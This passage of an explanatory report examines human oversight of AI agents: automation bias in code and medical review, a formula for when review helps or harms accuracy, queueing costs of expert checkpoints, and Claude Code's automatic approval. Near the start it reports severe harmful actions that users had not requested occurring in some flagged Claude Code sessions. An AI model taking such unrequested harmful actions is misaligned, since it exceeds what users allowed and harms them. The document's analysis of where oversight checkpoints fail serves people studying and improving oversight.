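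In normal use, people reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Most commands are safe, so the 3% rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Plans also give people more to disagree with, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for changes. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage more when they have something substantial to decide.

Anthropic also graded sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own setting, so differences in their work may partly explain the gap.

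These results are strong evidence against relying on people to approve a stream of similar, mostly harmless requests, but weak evidence about an accountant who reviews one report a day. The testers worked on code that wasn't theirs, and a wrong approval had no consequences for them. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, also doesn't report how often the automatic check blocked harmless commands in the experiment, so the comparison covers only one kind of mistake.

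### Reviewing a whole piece of work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested reviews closer to an expert's. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was right in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

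Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were about as confident when they had fixed the defect, so asking reviewers how sure they are would not reveal which reviews had failed. Time was a better sign, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

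More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, but the trend supports using experts as reviewers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Even the advanced programmers missed more than two in five defects, and 92% of all participants missed the defect in one task.

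A visible failure made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this small result holds, a reviewer who has just caught an error is most useful on the next item.

### Professionals who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, tested whether training keeps professionals from accepting an AI's errors. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half saw the model's real recommendations, and the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in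 three of the six cases.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The errors affected only half of the cases, so the gap in those cases was probably about twice as large. Consulting the model was also optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

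The trial had no group that worked without the model, so the gap in scores combines the harm of following wrong advice with the loss of the correct advice the other group received. A physician who ignored every wrong recommendation would still have scored lower than one who was given a right answer to copy. The trial shows that review by trained professionals doesn't neutralize the model's errors, but it can't separate automation bias from the difficulty of the cases.

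*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, some right and some wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was wrong instead of right, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. Like the trial, the study had no unassisted readings for comparison. The suggestions for the first ten images were all right, which probably led the readers to trust later ones too much.

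Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how physicians respond to a model's advice when it comes with sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions, for 736 answers in all. They first answered alone, then saw a model's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and gave a final answer.

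On 48 occasions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physicians kept their right answer 31 times (65%), but this depended heavily on the citations:

| Did the physician think a citation supported the model's answer? | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 8 of 23 (35%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| No | 23 of 25 (92%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

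Citation quality wasn't randomized, so the wrong answers that looked well supported may have been harder to spot for other reasons. But the pattern matters for any checkpoint that shows the reviewer a source. If the researcher agent takes a number from the wrong column of Boeing's filing but cites the right page, the accountant may trust it more than a number with no source.

Reviewers can do far better when they already know the right answer. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who saw the patient remembers what was said, whereas the physicians in the other studies had only the written case. According to the same review, omissions are harder to find because there is no incorrect text to notice.

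### How using agents may weaken reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that such lapses come less from individual carelessness than from the way developers build agents, and that long use makes them worse. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Someone who supervises an agent has to follow its plan, its tools and its intermediate results, usually while trying to get their own work done. The agent produces this material faster than a person can read it.
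2. People therefore fall back on shortcuts. They take fluent writing, a list of citations or a passed test as a sign that the work is right.
3. Because the agent does most of the work, they get less practice at it and lose the skills they need to recognize an error. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more reliable a system is, the less prepared its operators are for the rare cases when it fails.
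4. Developers may train later systems on users' approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, training rewards confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely.

The first two steps have good support. Participants in the Python study often treated a passed check as enough, despite the warning in their instructions. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is also consistent with these steps, though it shows fatigue within a session rather than a lasting loss of skill.

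The third step is less certain. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on skill loss under automation, developers' own accounts, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. None of this measures whether people who supervise agents for months become worse at finding agents' errors. The Python study showed no sign of such a decline, since frequent users of agents caught about as many defects as other participants, but 36 people are too few to rule one out. Mitchell and colleagues present the fourth step as a potential feedback loop and have no data from a system that went through it.

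One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in the middle of a long plan. Authorizing those actions is harder, but that doesn't show that people can't get better at it, and the Python study gives some reason to think they can.

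### Which remedies researchers have tested

Mitchell and colleagues propose more than twenty remedies. Some make reviewers think before they approve, and others save their attention for decisions that need it. The rest monitor the quality of reviews, maintain reviewers' skills, limit their workload, or give the job to people with the right expertise and incentives. The proposal includes no experiments, but other researchers have tested several of these ideas.

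Of the remedies, automatic checks before human review have the strongest evidence. Anthropic found that a classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. The classifier works for actions that are recognizably dangerous, but one like this probably wouldn't block a report with a plausible but false cost figure.

**Warnings about particular cases.** Qazi, Ali and colleagues (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 2026) gave 72 physicians ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, yellow or green rating for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating was the average judgment of three models from different families, so it gave physicians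 extra opinions as well as a reminder to be careful. The benefit may come mostly from those opinions, which would make this further evidence for automatic checks.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Three of the five tasks contained a planted error. Some participants first had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to predict what would happen if a step changed (the "what if" question), some did both, and some did neither. Those who identified assumptions accepted faulty work least often. They did significantly better than those who answered the "what if" question, but not significantly better than those who answered no question. Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so reviewers' preferences are a poor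 guide to which questions work.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which making people commit to an answer before seeing the model's, and similar interruptions, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, in which three such methods all failed. The dermatology physicians had to commit to an answer first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the model contradicted.

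*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The time saved is useful, but the added confidence could make people less likely to check again.

In the Python study, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Everyone got this feedback, so the improvement could have come from practice instead. The result still gives some support to Mitchell and colleagues' recommendation to plant known errors and tell reviewers which ones they missed.

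Reviewers are hard to monitor. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants were idle at the keyboard 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 43% of the time where they missed it, presumably because careful reviewers stop to read and think. Software that scored reviewers by activity would penalize them for these pauses. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reading the work.

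None of these studies tested breaks, rotation between tasks, or regular practice without AI. The decline in vigilance in Anthropic's experiment makes breaks an obvious remedy to test, but no participant took a scheduled break, so the experiment doesn't show whether vigilance recovers after one.

### When review makes good work worse

Suppose that a share *p* of an agent's answers are right before review. The reviewer fixes a share *f* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *h* of the right ones. Review then adds (1 − *p*)*f* right answers and removes *ph*, which gives:

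**accuracy after review = p + (1 − p)f − ph**

A reviewer has to notice an error and then find the right answer, so *f*, the share of errors fixed, can't be higher than the detection rate. A reviewer who notices 75% of errors and correctly fixes 80% of those has an *f* of 0.6. Even when a program does the checking, an error that is caught may not be corrected. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, a third of the false figures that the checks caught disappeared and were never replaced with the right ones.

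The table shows how a reviewer with an *f* of 0.6 and an *h* of 0.05 affects the work of increasingly capable agents.

| Accuracy before review | Gained from fixed errors | Lost from spoiled answers | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24 points | 3 points | 81% |
| 80% | 12 points | 4 points | 88% |
| 92.3% | 4.6 points | 4.6 points | 92.3% |
| 95% | 3 points | 4.75 points | 93.25% |
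| 99% | 0.6 points | 4.95 points | 94.65% |

The same person who helps an agent that is 80% accurate makes one that is 95% accurate worse. Gains and losses balance when (1 − *p*)*f* = *ph*, so review breaks even at:

**p = f / (f + h)**

Here that is 0.6 / 0.65, or about 92%. This reviewer also limits final accuracy to 95%, because it would change 5% of even a perfect agent's answers from right to wrong.

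For a very accurate agent, preventing bad corrections helps more than finding more errors. At 95% accuracy, raising *f* from 0.6 to 0.9 would bring the reviewed work only to 94.75%, still worse than no review. Lowering *h* from 0.05 to 0.01 instead would bring it to 97.05%. One way to lower *h* is to let the accountant change a figure only if she can point to the line in the filing that contradicts it. She would then fix fewer of the errors that no line contradicts, but she would also overrule fewer correct figures from memory.

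The dermatology study provides real values for the formula. Chanda and colleagues emphasize that the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they had the model's help. Their published counts also imply how accurate the model was by itself:

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (644) | 577 | 67 |
| Model wrong (92) | 31 | 61 |

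The model alone was right 87.5% of the time, and physician review lowered its accuracy by 4.9 points. The physicians corrected 31 of its 92 wrong answers (*f* = 0.34) but changed 67 of its 644 right answers to wrong ones (*h* = 0.10). At those rates, review improves accuracy only if the model is right less than about 76% of the time.

Most of the loss came from physicians who trusted the model too little. In 61 of the 67 spoiled cases, the physician started with a wrong answer and didn't switch to the model's right one. Following wrong advice did less damage. If the physicians had kept every right answer that the model contradicted, the final accuracy would have been 84.9%, still lower than the model's. In the other 44 cases where the model was wrong, the physician's first answer was also wrong, and no physician reached the right answer after seeing the advice.

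Reviewers can also do net harm even when they rarely change their minds. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumor cells in tissue samples, with AI advice on 560 assessments. They changed their estimate to the AI's side of a clinical threshold only 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which can make review look worse than it is. A hospital would accept a few unnecessary wording changes to prevent one overdose. The formula also uses a single *p* for all cases, although an agent's accuracy usually varies. Suppose an agent is right on 98.75% of four fifths of its cases and on 80% of the rest, for an average of 95%. With the same *f* and *h* as before, accuracy rises to 96.6% if the accountant reviews only the harder fifth, but falls to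 93.25% if she reviews everything. This assumes that the pipeline can identify the hard cases and that she reviews them as well as she does the others. The rule for asking an imperfect expert has the same weakness.

An operator who wants to know whether review helps therefore has to measure *h* as well as *f*. Planted errors can measure only *f*, so measuring *h* requires a sample of the agent's answers, saved before review and later confirmed as right. Many pipelines keep only the final version, so they have no record of the right answers that reviewers made wrong.

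### Whether the reviewer or the model knows more

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In most of them, a person made the final decision after seeing an AI's suggestion. Most of the AI systems were older than today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of them new. The figures below are differences in performance, measured in standard deviations.

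| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, AI helped people, but the combination did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The dermatology study shows the same pattern. Comparing the combination with the better of the two is a demanding test, because the better one is identified after the results are in, and an organization may not know in advance whether its experts or its agents are better. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis allow that comparison. AI agents also searched for studies and extracted the data for that analysis, with small checks by the researchers, so some of the figures could be wrong.

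In the 2024 analysis, the outcome depended mostly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows this clearly, because the AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
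|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

In the correction formula, *p* was the same for both tasks, but the reviewers' skill differed. People who could recognize the birds could also tell when the AI had misidentified one, while people who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews had no good way to decide when to overrule it.

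The 2024 analysis also found losses when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27) and a small gain when they created something (+0.19), although the gain could be due to chance. The newer analysis found better results when people and AI did different parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues note that studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways, but the result favors giving the expert a separate job over having them repeat the agent's work.

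Trials with physicians had similar results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested whether access to GPT-4 improved physicians' diagnoses in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access made no significant difference, although the model did well by itself. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians improved whether they saw the model's opinion before or after forming their own, but did not clearly beat the model alone in either case.

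### Experts and models at choosing experiments

Research pipelines often bring in an expert when the agents decide which experiment to run, on the assumption that people judge this better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this assumption on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. Either a person or a model proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran all the experiments, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison.

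Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on one processor. The 24 human experts had worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to study the relevant literature beforehand, and at least two of them attempted each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn compared every model with the best human attempt on each problem.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that best attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score, the model would need about 17. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models on these problems has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

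An expert who reviews such a model's work is in the same position as the people who judged the hotel reviews. If she changes its next experiment because another seems more promising, she is more likely than before to replace a better choice with a worse one. TasteVal didn't test this directly, because the experts and the models worked separately. A team of both might still do better than either alone.

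The problems also favored the models in some respects. Each had a clearly defined goal and a quick, reliable score, while a real project may have neither. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the older Claude Opus 5.0 relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts could still see their scores, so the drop exaggerates the model's disadvantage. With only four problems, it could also be due to chance.

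The experts were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was real. The best experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. The model rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. An expert reviewing the pipeline's results could help by asking for repeated runs, though an engineer could also write that requirement into the software, as Meta's engineers did for its advertising models.

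The test did not cover choosing the problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn regard as an important part of research judgment. So far there is no comparable evidence that models are better at it.

### Information that only the expert has

In the studies where reviewers added little, the expert and the model had the same information. The written medical cases contained everything needed to answer, and the research problems came with their goals and data, so the expert could help only by judging that information better. In most workplaces, experts often know things that the model has no access to.

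| What the expert supplies | Example in the financial pipeline | What would make the expert unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Local facts | The client's own accounts count shipping as a cost of sales | Someone records the fact where the agents will find it |
| Intentions | The client wants to know whether to keep a supplier | The client says so, or an agent asks |
| Unpublished data | Cost figures for the quarter that has just ended | Access to the data |
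| Judgment of shared information | Whether an 8% rise in costs is worrying | A model with better judgment than the expert |

A more capable model may make better use of the first three once it has them, but it can't learn from public sources what the client said in a meeting. The tool-building study is consistent with this, since people often had to supply database names and passwords. Access to private information would also help explain why clinicians correct notes of their own consultations so well.

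The correction formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time, both about which accounting treatment the client uses and about whether a cost increase is worrying. The accountant knows which treatment the client uses, so she fixes 90% of the agent's errors and spoils 1% of its right answers, which raises accuracy to 98.6%. She has no special information about the cost increase, so she fixes 30% of the errors and spoils 10% of the right answers, which lowers accuracy to 87%. These numbers are invented, but the 30% and 10% are close to what the dermatologists achieved.

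With a single approve button for the whole report, the accountant approves the facts and the analysis together. She could instead confirm a short list of facts and assumptions, such as the accounting treatment and the purpose of the report, and leave the analysis to the agent. When she disagrees with a conclusion, she can give the agent the fact behind her objection and have it redo the analysis, instead of rewriting the conclusion herself. If she can't name such a fact, her objection is a matter of judgment, and whether to accept it depends on how well she and the model have each done on similar questions.

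## What expert review costs in time, throughput and autonomy

An accountant who knows something the agents don't can improve a report, but her help also has drawbacks. The checkpoint-value formula combines these drawbacks into a single number, *C*, even though they don't rise and fall together.

### Five costs that a count of interventions hides

| Cost | What it covers | Example in the financial pipeline |
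|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | Reading, deciding and answering | The accountant spends 20 minutes comparing figures with a filing |
| Waiting | The time a run stands still, including the time before the expert opens the request | She is in a meeting until noon |
| Interrupted parallel work | Time lost on the expert's other tasks and on other runs that need her | She loses her place in an audit |
| Rework | Redoing rejected work and reviewing it again | The analyst recalculates every ratio, and she checks them |
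| Lost autonomy | Stretches of work that the system could have completed alone | A run that could have finished overnight stops in the evening |

Researchers often report only the number of interventions, which can mislead. Suppose the accountant takes an average of 10 minutes to notice a request, then spends either 30 minutes on one plan or 15 seconds on each of twenty approvals.

| | One plan review | Twenty approvals |
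|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 1 | 20 |
| Expert time | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time the run stands still | 40 minutes | 205 minutes |

The plan review takes six times as much of her time but delays the run only a fifth as long. Which is less of a burden depends on whether her time or the deadline matters more.

How long a pause delays the work also depends on when it happens. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started a coding agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished code changes in the morning. The agent had worked until 5 a.m. If it had stopped to ask a question at 10:30 p.m., it could have lost the whole night, even if the answer took ten seconds, whereas the same question at 10:30 a.m. might have delayed it by a few minutes.

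### How many runs one expert can support

An expert who needs 20 minutes per review can do 24 in an eight-hour day, enough for four runs with six checkpoints each or eight runs with three. The agents can often complete far more runs in that time. The economics pipeline described earlier needs up to 25 minutes per paper, so a single copy could write 19 papers in eight hours. Its two gates would require 38 reviews, which at 20 minutes each would take an expert more than one and a half working days.

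Rejected work takes up more of this capacity because the expert has to review it again after it is corrected. Suppose she rejects 40% of the outputs she reviews, the share that experts found wrong in the health technology study, and rejects corrected work at the same rate. Each checkpoint then needs an average of 1 / (1 − 0.4) = 1.67 reviews. Her 24 reviews cover about 14 checkpoints, which is enough for 2.4 runs with six checkpoints each, instead of four.

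### Waiting for a busy expert

Even those figures are too optimistic, because they leave no slack. Requests come in bunches, and an expert with no free time never catches up. The simplest model in queueing theory has a single server, here the expert, and gives the average wait before a review starts:

**wait = review time × load / (1 − load)**

The load is the share of the expert's working time that reviews take up.

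| Load | Reviews in eight hours | Average wait before a 20-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 20 minutes |
| 75% | 18 | 1 hour |
| 90% | 21.6 | 3 hours |
| 95% | 22.8 | 6 hours 20 minutes |

Raising reviewer load from 50% to 90% yields 80% more reviews but makes each wait nine times as long. A run with six checkpoints would wait a total of two hours at 50% load and 18 hours, more than two working days, at 90%.

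The model assumes that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, one expert handles them in order, and the load has lasted long enough for the queue to settle. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly 20 minutes, the waits would be half as long.

The three-hour figure also requires many runs, because at 90% load an average of eight requests are waiting. If an expert supports only four runs, and each stops until she answers, a new request has at most three others ahead of it, or about an hour of work. However, the model leaves out nights and weekends, and a request that misses the end of the day may wait another 16 hours.

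If two experts, each with a 90% load, take requests from one shared list, the average wait falls from three hours to about 85 minutes, because each request goes to whoever is free first. This only works if either expert can judge any of the cases.

A review also delays the requests behind it. In this model, each additional review adds about 40 minutes of waiting for other requests when the expert is at 50% load, and about 30 hours, spread over many requests, at 90%. In the earlier example, the check after the researcher was worth 24.5 per report before any cost of delay. If each hour of delay costs 1, counting both the report's own wait and the delay to other requests, the check is worth 23.5 at 50% load and −8.5 at 90%. A manager who counted only the report's own three-hour wait at 90% load would still value the check at 21.5.

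### Agents that share one person's attention

Agents can reduce this congestion by looking for an answer before they ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks one piece of information, which existing records may contain. In each period, an agent can search the records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent that has asked can keep searching, and withdraws its question if it finds the answer.

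The model counts four costs: delay, searches, notifying the person, and the person's time to answer. Every failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. For an agent with no other work left, Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy needs only two limits on the number of failed searches, one before asking and one after. Once it has asked, the agent should search again, in periods when the person is unavailable, as long as

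**q × (η + w/a) > c**

Here *q* is the chance that the next search succeeds and *c* is the cost of that search. A successful search saves the cost of an answer, η, and the cost of waiting for the person. The person is available in any period with probability *a*, so the expected wait is 1/*a* periods, at a cost of *w* each.

The limit before asking also depends on the cost of notifying the person, which the agent can still avoid at that point. In one of their examples, an answer and a period of delay each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. The records contain the answer with probability 0.6, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. After asking, the agent should give up searching after five failures. Before asking, the limit varies:

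| Cost of notifying the person | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

An agent can be better off asking an expert sooner when it has other work to do. Suppose the researcher agent doesn't know which accounting treatment the client uses. If it still has figures to extract, it can keep extracting them while the accountant answers, whereas searching the client's old reports would take time away from that work. If it has nothing else to do, it may as well search first.

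In another example, adding one unit of independent work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. The proof covers a simplified case and a narrow range of values. In this example, the result holds only if the chance that the records contain the answer is between 42% and 52.5%. But in wider numerical tests, more independent work raised the best expected number of human answers in at least 88% of settings. A falling deferral rate, like HILA's, therefore doesn't by itself show that agents are using an expert's time well.

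The best order for a person to answer agents' questions depends on all the questions waiting. In one example, the person should answer an urgent question before a less urgent one, even though the agent with the urgent question could probably find the answer in the records. If a third question arrives that only the person can answer, the order of the first two reverses. The agent with the urgent question should now search the records, because the search will probably succeed and leave the person free for the other two questions. No priority score calculated from one task at a time can give the right order in both cases.

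Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking, but only 1.1% lower than that of a similar policy that considered each task alone. In larger simulations, its advantage over the similar policy grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48, so this kind of coordination matters little to someone with a handful of agents. The model also assumes that every answer is right, that agents never guess and redo the work later, and that a person can't answer several questions in one sitting, though people often do.

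### Asking less when the queue is long

Which cases are worth sending also depends on how busy the expert is. The earlier threshold rule, to ask when *p* < 1 − *C*/*W*, treats the cost *C* of a question as fixed. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) replaces *C* with the full cost of adding one more case, including the waiting it causes. Its main result about the best policy is that the threshold falls as the queue grows.

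In their experiments, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each case in the queue costs 0.03 per round. The expert can finish a case in 35% of rounds. If waiting cost nothing, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. Applying their formula to the last case of a run gives these thresholds:

| Cases already waiting | Ask if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
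| 1 | 61% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 7 | 9% |

Earlier in a run, the threshold can be lower still because more cases are on the way.

To use this rule, the system has to learn how often the agent is right at each level of confidence, and it can learn this only from cases the expert has reviewed. As with SmartPause, a system that stops asking for reviews too early may never correct its mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious low estimate of accuracy until more reviews come in. They prove that the extra loss from having to learn grows slowly with the number of cases, and that no method can do much better in general.

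Tests of the method used math and medical questions, small Qwen models and a simulated expert who was always right. Ignoring the queue hurt performance most when the expert was slow, and made little difference when the expert finished each case before the next arrived. Assuming that agreement among a model's answers measured its accuracy also hurt performance. When all 20 of the larger model's answers to a medical question agreed, they were right only 79% of the time.

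The rule reduces the total cost, but it makes review depend on how busy the expert is. A report that the accountant would check in a quiet week might go out unchecked at the end of the quarter, when clients may rely on it most. An operator can prevent this by assigning a higher cost to errors in such reports, or by requiring approval for them however long the queue is.

### Claude Code without step-by-step approval

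Automatic approval removed most of the pauses in Claude Code, a widely used agent. Vorwerck reports that, across all Claude Code usage, Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Anthropic also reports that, at its Team and Enterprise customers, users with automatic approval ship about 25% more pull requests. This difference may not be an effect of automatic approval, because Anthropic describes no random assignment and these users may already have been more productive or had work that suited the feature.

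Even if these figures are taken at face value, uninterrupted work increased ninefold while output rose by only 25%. Many approvals probably took only seconds, and developers still had to decide what to build and check the result. Many users had also turned off approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands. People who find frequent checkpoints tiresome may remove the important ones along with the rest.

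Some users keep manual approval where mistakes would be serious. The Nuro engineer reviews anything that goes to another team, and an engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action when working on live infrastructure. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the automatic check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

When agents produce more work, human reviewers can become the bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The table shows roughly what had changed by April 2026.

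| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

Pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

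If the shares and totals cover the same periods, the number of pull requests that received a written human comment grew about 1.7 times, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers, while the number with no human review grew about ninefold. The average reviewer therefore gave about as much detailed feedback as before, and the company handled the rest with quick approvals and automatic review. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer see.

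Pull requests labeled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the delay probably doesn't come from extra rework. The labels aren't assigned at random, though, and the labeled pull requests may contain more complex changes.

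The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did follow-up bug fixes. The lost human reviews may have caught few bugs, or the automatic reviewers may have replaced them successfully. But these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that has become harder to maintain, so they rule out only a sudden collapse in quality.

It is also unclear how much of the doubling came from AI. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with the trend among coworkers. They estimate that using AI multiplied output by about 1.5, and that the rest of the increase affected all developers at the same time. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest, so gains at other companies would probably be smaller.

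### Ways to cut the cost

| Method | What it saves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Batching requests | Interruptions to the expert's other work | Speed, since requests wait for the next session |
| Asynchronous review | Time the pipeline stands still | Work that depends on something the expert later rejects |
| Sampling | Expert hours | Errors in the cases nobody checks |
| Fewer checkpoints as a record builds up | Expert hours and waiting | Protection if the agent or the task changes |

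Batching works best when many runs are at the same stage. If the accountant reviews requests twice a day, a run with six checkpoints in sequence takes about three days, however fast the agents are. With ten reports at the same stage, she could check the researcher's figures for all ten in the morning and the analyses in the afternoon. But a long session of similar requests can cause the fatigue described in the previous section.

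Asynchronous review can work in two ways. In the model by Wang and colleagues, an agent waiting for an answer does only work that doesn't depend on it, so no work is wasted. A pipeline can also proceed as if the expert had already approved. For example, the analyst could calculate ratios from unchecked figures, then discard the ratios if the accountant finds a mistake.

The second method saves less than it seems to. Agents may finish the whole report in minutes, while the accountant takes three hours to respond. By then, the agents may already have invented an explanation for a wrong cost figure, and the check between stages has in effect become a final review. The agents can easily redo the work, but she has to read the new version. The method is also unsuitable before an irreversible action, such as sending the report.

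If the accountant checked a random quarter of the outputs, her 24 reviews could cover 16 runs with six checkpoints each. But if she found 75% of the errors in the outputs she reviewed, she would find only about 19% of all errors.

Building a record that justifies removing a checkpoint can take weeks or months. At four runs a day, with one result per checkpoint per run, collecting the 60 clean cases needed to be fairly sure that the error rate is below 5% would take 15 working days. The 300 needed for a 1% limit would take 75 working days, or about three and a half months.

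People who stop approving every step may still spend time on oversight. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an Anthropic study which found that experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often. A count of approvals doesn't include the time they spend monitoring the agent.

### Oversight that the law requires

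For some systems, the law limits how far an operator can cut review to save time. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

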